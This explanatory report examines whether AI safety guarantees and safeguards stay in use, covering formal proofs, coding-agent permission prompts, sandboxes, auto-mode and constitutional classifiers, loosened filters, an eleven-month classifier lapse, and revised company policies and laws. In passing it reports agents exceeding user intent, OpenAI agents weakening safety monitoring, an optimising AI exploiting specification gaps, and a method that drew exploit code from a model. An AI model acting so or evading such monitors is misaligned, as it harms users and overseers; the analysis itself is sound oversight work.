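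Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that these programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the theorem was true. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they also rule out any such error introduced by the compiler.

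These proofs leave a great deal uncovered. Each proof concerns one test program, which may use only some of the library's functions. It assumes a single thread of execution and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, while most phones and laptops use other chips. It also does not show that the output is right, so an image library that turned every photograph black could pass. The seL4 proof is much stronger because it shows that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires.

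Software proofs also do not stop an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers.

### Can the model and the specification be good enough?

Cheap proofs weaken the objection that guaranteed safe AI is unaffordable, but they do less to answer objections about the world model and the specification. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that known physics covers everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules grounded in experiment.

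Other critics answered that knowing the basic laws is not enough. Nobody can work out from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure, so engineers rely on approximations tailored to each problem and fitted to measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that a verifier could not determine whether a molecule is poisonous even from perfect physics, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

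The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised a different worry, that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems much less pressing, because the models behind the failures in earlier sections were wrong about things like brakes, track layouts and heater strength, all of which engineers already had the physics to describe.

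People are harder to model than machines. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This keeps the proof sound but makes the controller conservative, which is why prototype driverless cars ended up taking the exit ramp. Mobileye's rule for safe following distance covers only reasonable behaviour, which gives the car more freedom but weakens the guarantee.

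The specification can fail even when the model is accurate. In the reservoir example, the specification doesn't protect people fishing below the dam. An AI that earns money from electricity might learn to hold the water back and then release 0.4 metres an hour as soon as prices jump, sweeping away anyone fishing there without breaking either limit. The harder a system optimises, the more likely it is to find such gaps. Critics of Omohundro's proposals noted that a program could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests, and that nobody knows how to write a specification that rules out every harm of this kind.

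Omohundro proposes a narrower goal of protecting particular pieces of infrastructure, such as cryptographic keys, sensors and the chips that run AI, and designing them from the start so that engineers can verify them. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is fairly easy to specify that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials. Critics replied that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and expected the transition to verified infrastructure to be the most dangerous period.

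Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, as the parameters in Mobileye's rule do. They recommend using both proof and testing. A test on the real machine can reveal something the model left out.

Engineers can already guarantee well-defined properties of software, and guarantees look feasible for physical systems that they can describe in a few equations. But nobody has defined harmful advice precisely enough to verify that a general assistant advising millions of people won't give it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the worst dangers must pass through a few places that engineers can specify, such as a DNA synthesiser, or could arise almost anywhere.

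### Would people keep using a guarantee?

Users may abandon a safety guarantee even if engineers can provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that people have an incentive to disregard costly safety measures, but expect some forms of guaranteed safe AI to reduce that incentive by spreading the cost across systems. A company has to repeat a full set of tests for each new system, but once researchers have good specifications and verification methods, checking another system should cost little.

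Recent progress in AI-written proofs supports that argument, but the progress applies to the cost of producing a guarantee, which the builders of Paris Metro line 14 paid only once. Working with the controller every day adds a second cost, as it did at Bayer's plant. Even if the proof were free, the reservoir's owner would lose money every time the gatekeeper blocked a harmless release.

Quick proofs could also reduce the second cost by making the world model easier to refine. If records show that the inflow never exceeds 0.15 metres an hour in the dry season, the gatekeeper can use that figure for those months. The highest possible level after the first release in the table would then be 9.90 metres, and the release would pass. The companies in the German robot trial hesitated to make such adjustments because they required a new risk assessment. A proof that takes minutes to redo would remove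 part of that obstacle.

It would also make unjustified detuning easier, since a manager who enters 0.15 in the wet season could have a new certificate the same afternoon. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people audit them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a stricter remedy, using secure hardware to enforce rules about who may change a safety rule, for example after a vote. That could stop the manager from editing the number, but not from buying a controller without the hardware. They propose a global standard to prevent this, which would require the kind of international agreement that ARIA now considers less likely.

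Users have much less reason to abandon a proved software library than a provably safe controller, because a library proved not to crash need not interrupt anyone's work. The greater risk is that nobody keeps the proof up to date. Each proof applies to one version of the code, and volunteers maintain many open-source libraries. If nobody reruns the prover after the next update, users will be running unproved code even though nobody decided to drop the guarantee, much as the train protection at Southall lapsed for lack of qualified drivers.

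## Safeguards on deployed AI systems: which have been loosened and which kept

The safeguards on today's AI systems have been tested but not proven to work. Companies try to break them, sometimes for thousands of hours, and adjust them when attackers get through or users complain. Their history therefore shows how users and companies treat a safeguard that slows them down, but not whether they would treat a proven one differently. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the products they describe.

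### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer, so it can delete the wrong files or send a password to the wrong place. Anthropic therefore designed its agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before changing a file or running a command. The prompt is like an interlock in which a person, instead of a sensor, confirms that the action is safe before it proceeds.

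Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to questions that are less frequent and matter more to them.

An experiment gives better evidence that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own files, so people with something to lose may do better. But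 the stakes were equally low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't explain the decline.

Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every command run through a programming language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. Either 24% or 48% of all active users had a rule this broad, depending on whether Anthropic's percentages are of users with rules or of all active users. These users still have the prompts installed, but their rules bypass them for the commands that could do the most damage.

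People also seem to use automatic approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that this rises above 40% by about 750 sessions. Some of the increase may be a selection effect, because people who dislike being interrupted may also be the heaviest users.

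### Sandboxes and automatic approval

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced an alternative, a sandbox that confines the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it work within those limits without asking permission. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The sandbox serves the same purpose as a setup mode on a factory machine.

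Of the safeguards in this section, the sandbox is closest to a provably safe controller, because it enforces fixed limits however the AI behaves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for such limits over relying on prompts or the model's own training. It also describes failures in which the sandbox's limits held, but something harmful passed through network routes they were meant to allow. Anthropic revised its designs in response.

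A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to configure it for each new capability, and that tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Anthropic therefore built a second alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, since users can reverse those edits. Most other actions go to a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

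The second check makes the system much more permissive. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

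Anthropic also made needless blocks less disruptive. When the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, usually without the user stepping in. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Unlike a false alarm on a factory machine, which stops the line, a false alarm here usually makes the agent try again.

In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier had missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

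Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, no attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks. The test is therefore limited evidence about the classifier, since the models resisted nearly every attempt without it.

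On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and Anthropic stopped charging those users for the computing it needs. When a session enters auto mode, the software sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. This blocks the most common bypass, though users can still switch to another mode.

Whether auto mode is a weaker safeguard than the prompts it replaces depends on how the user handled those prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode adds protection for the many people who were approving prompts without reading them or had turned them off.

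Auto mode also saves users time, which gives them a reason to keep it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many users have since turned auto mode off, so it is too early to say whether people have kept it.

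### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

Another kind of classifier protects the public from users by monitoring chatbot conversations and blocking those that might help someone build, for example, a chemical weapon. Both users and the company have some reason to want it loosened, because users gain nothing when it wrongly blocks them and the company pays for the extra computing.

Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers because developers start from a "constitution", a written list of what is and is not allowed. An AI model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical.

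*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version of the classifiers had smaller drawbacks, increasing refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, too few to distinguish from chance.

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic presented these costs as compatible with practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, said the same costs had limited how practical the system was to deploy. It described a successor that, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds only about 1% to computing costs.

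Most of the saving comes from checking in two steps, as auto mode does. A probe that needs very little compute reads signals the model already produces while it writes an answer. It sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. The table shows the versions Cunningham and colleagues compared.

| Version | Computing cost, with the older system at 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
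|---|---|---|
| Older system, questions and answers checked separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, they fall by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because the older system in this comparison already refused far less than the version measured in 2025. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two before it, and its main advantage over them is lower cost. The refusal rates probably overstate wrongful refusals, since some blocked requests may have been dangerous. At 0.05%, the system blocks about one request in 2,000, so most people would rarely notice it.

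Lower cost made the classifiers easier to keep, but it can't be the only reason Anthropic kept them. The company began using them on its released models in May 2025, well before it published the cheaper design. Its safety policy at the time required stronger protection for models that might help people make such weapons, so dropping the classifiers would have meant breaking that policy or holding back the model.

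### One model's filters, tightened and loosened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When one blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive, as retries do in auto mode, but they still frustrate users who are paying for the better model.

The cybersecurity filter soon became stricter. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the company saw little danger in the method. It still trained a classifier that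 blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The model returned on 1 July. As with California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips, losing access to customers gave Anthropic a strong reason to act quickly.

By contrast, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms or laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests that could serve either medicine or weapons research, such as virology questions, still go to the weaker model.

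This is detuning, though it may have been justified. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it published no figures for how many the old and new versions miss. Outsiders therefore know how much convenience users gained, but they can't tell whether the change reduced protection or by how much.

Another safeguard on Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models, but Anthropic had not made it visible to the users it affected. AI researchers protested against this, including some who usually side with the company on safety, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Fortune, 2026). Hiding a safeguard may avoid complaints at first, but it also keeps users from reporting its mistakes.

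### Eleven months without the filters

The most serious lapse came from a software setting, not from complaints. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models.

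Anthropic later had one of its models search every message from the contractors' platforms. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards, which left 62. The search therefore found little sign of misuse, but it relied on a model to judge the conversations after they had happened.

As at Southall, nobody had decided to give up the safeguard. Someone needed to check that the classifiers were running, and the missing logs made that harder. Making the classifiers cheaper or more accurate, or proving them correct, would not have helped.

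### Promises that companies can rewrite

AI companies also publish policies stating which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. These policies can require individual safeguards, such as a classifier, before a model's release. Each company writes its own policy and can change it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, now allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have raised the danger, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

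The revision also removed persuasion from the list of abilities that OpenAI tracks for risk of severe harm. The company said it would handle that risk through its rules for users and for how its models behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) without listing this among the changes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the company, argued that such decisions now depended on competition rather than safety. The clause about competitors partly supports him because it permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, but it does not show that the company has done so.

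Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped an unconditional promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic still says it would delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

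Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody for the company to stop while its competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the science of testing was too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that, without fixed limits, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

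Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company protects the public only if others don't take its place. ARIA had the same problem with its gatekeepers. But the old promise was meant for situations like this, in which stopping would mean losing ground to competitors. A commitment gives the public little assurance if the company withdraws it when competition makes it hard to keep. It is also hard to tell whether a company has honestly changed its mind when it benefits from its own decision.

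Anthropic changed the policy again within six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. METR had extensive access to private data when it reviewed the part on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

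### How much the safeguards contribute

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating in another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

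Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. If they are right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, as were the harmless start-ups at Bayer's plant, and a safeguard that makes little difference today could become important as models improve, by which time a company may have loosened it.

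AI agents can themselves also weaken safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, independence and completion of its task, according to THE Journal, an education-technology magazine. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can only finish by getting around a rule. This would make the model conservative by design, and customers would lose out whenever a rule blocked something harmless. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows how well models will follow it or whether Microsoft will keep it if customers complain.

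### What the law requires companies to keep

Several laws now limit how freely the largest developers can change their safety practices. The table lists the main duties these laws impose for the most advanced models.

| Law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission able to enforce these duties since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
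| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

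None of these laws requires a developer to use a particular safeguard on a general-purpose model, such as a permission prompt, a sandbox or a blocking classifier. The EU's law comes closest to regulating the result, because it requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them, but it lets them choose how. The Next Web reports that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law is more specific about high-risk uses such as hiring, where its rules call for people to be able to stop the system.

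California's law requires a company to keep the promises in its framework for as long as they remain there. A developer that promises to run a classifier and then quietly switches it off could face a penalty. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law makes loosening visible without preventing it. Had the law applied to OpenAI's 2025 revision, the company would have had to publish a justification for its material changes.

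Britain's railway regulations went further and named the equipment, which is still in use. Requiring a specific safeguard for AI would be riskier, because the methods change quickly. A law written in early 2025 might have required the older constitutional classifiers, which cost far more to run and stop fewer attacks than their successors. It might also have required permission prompts, which most of Anthropic's testers approved without noticing the danger.

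Leaving the choice to companies makes outside checks more important. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who examined only a company's written policies could have missed the setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for its contractors. Finding it would have required a test on the contractors' platforms.
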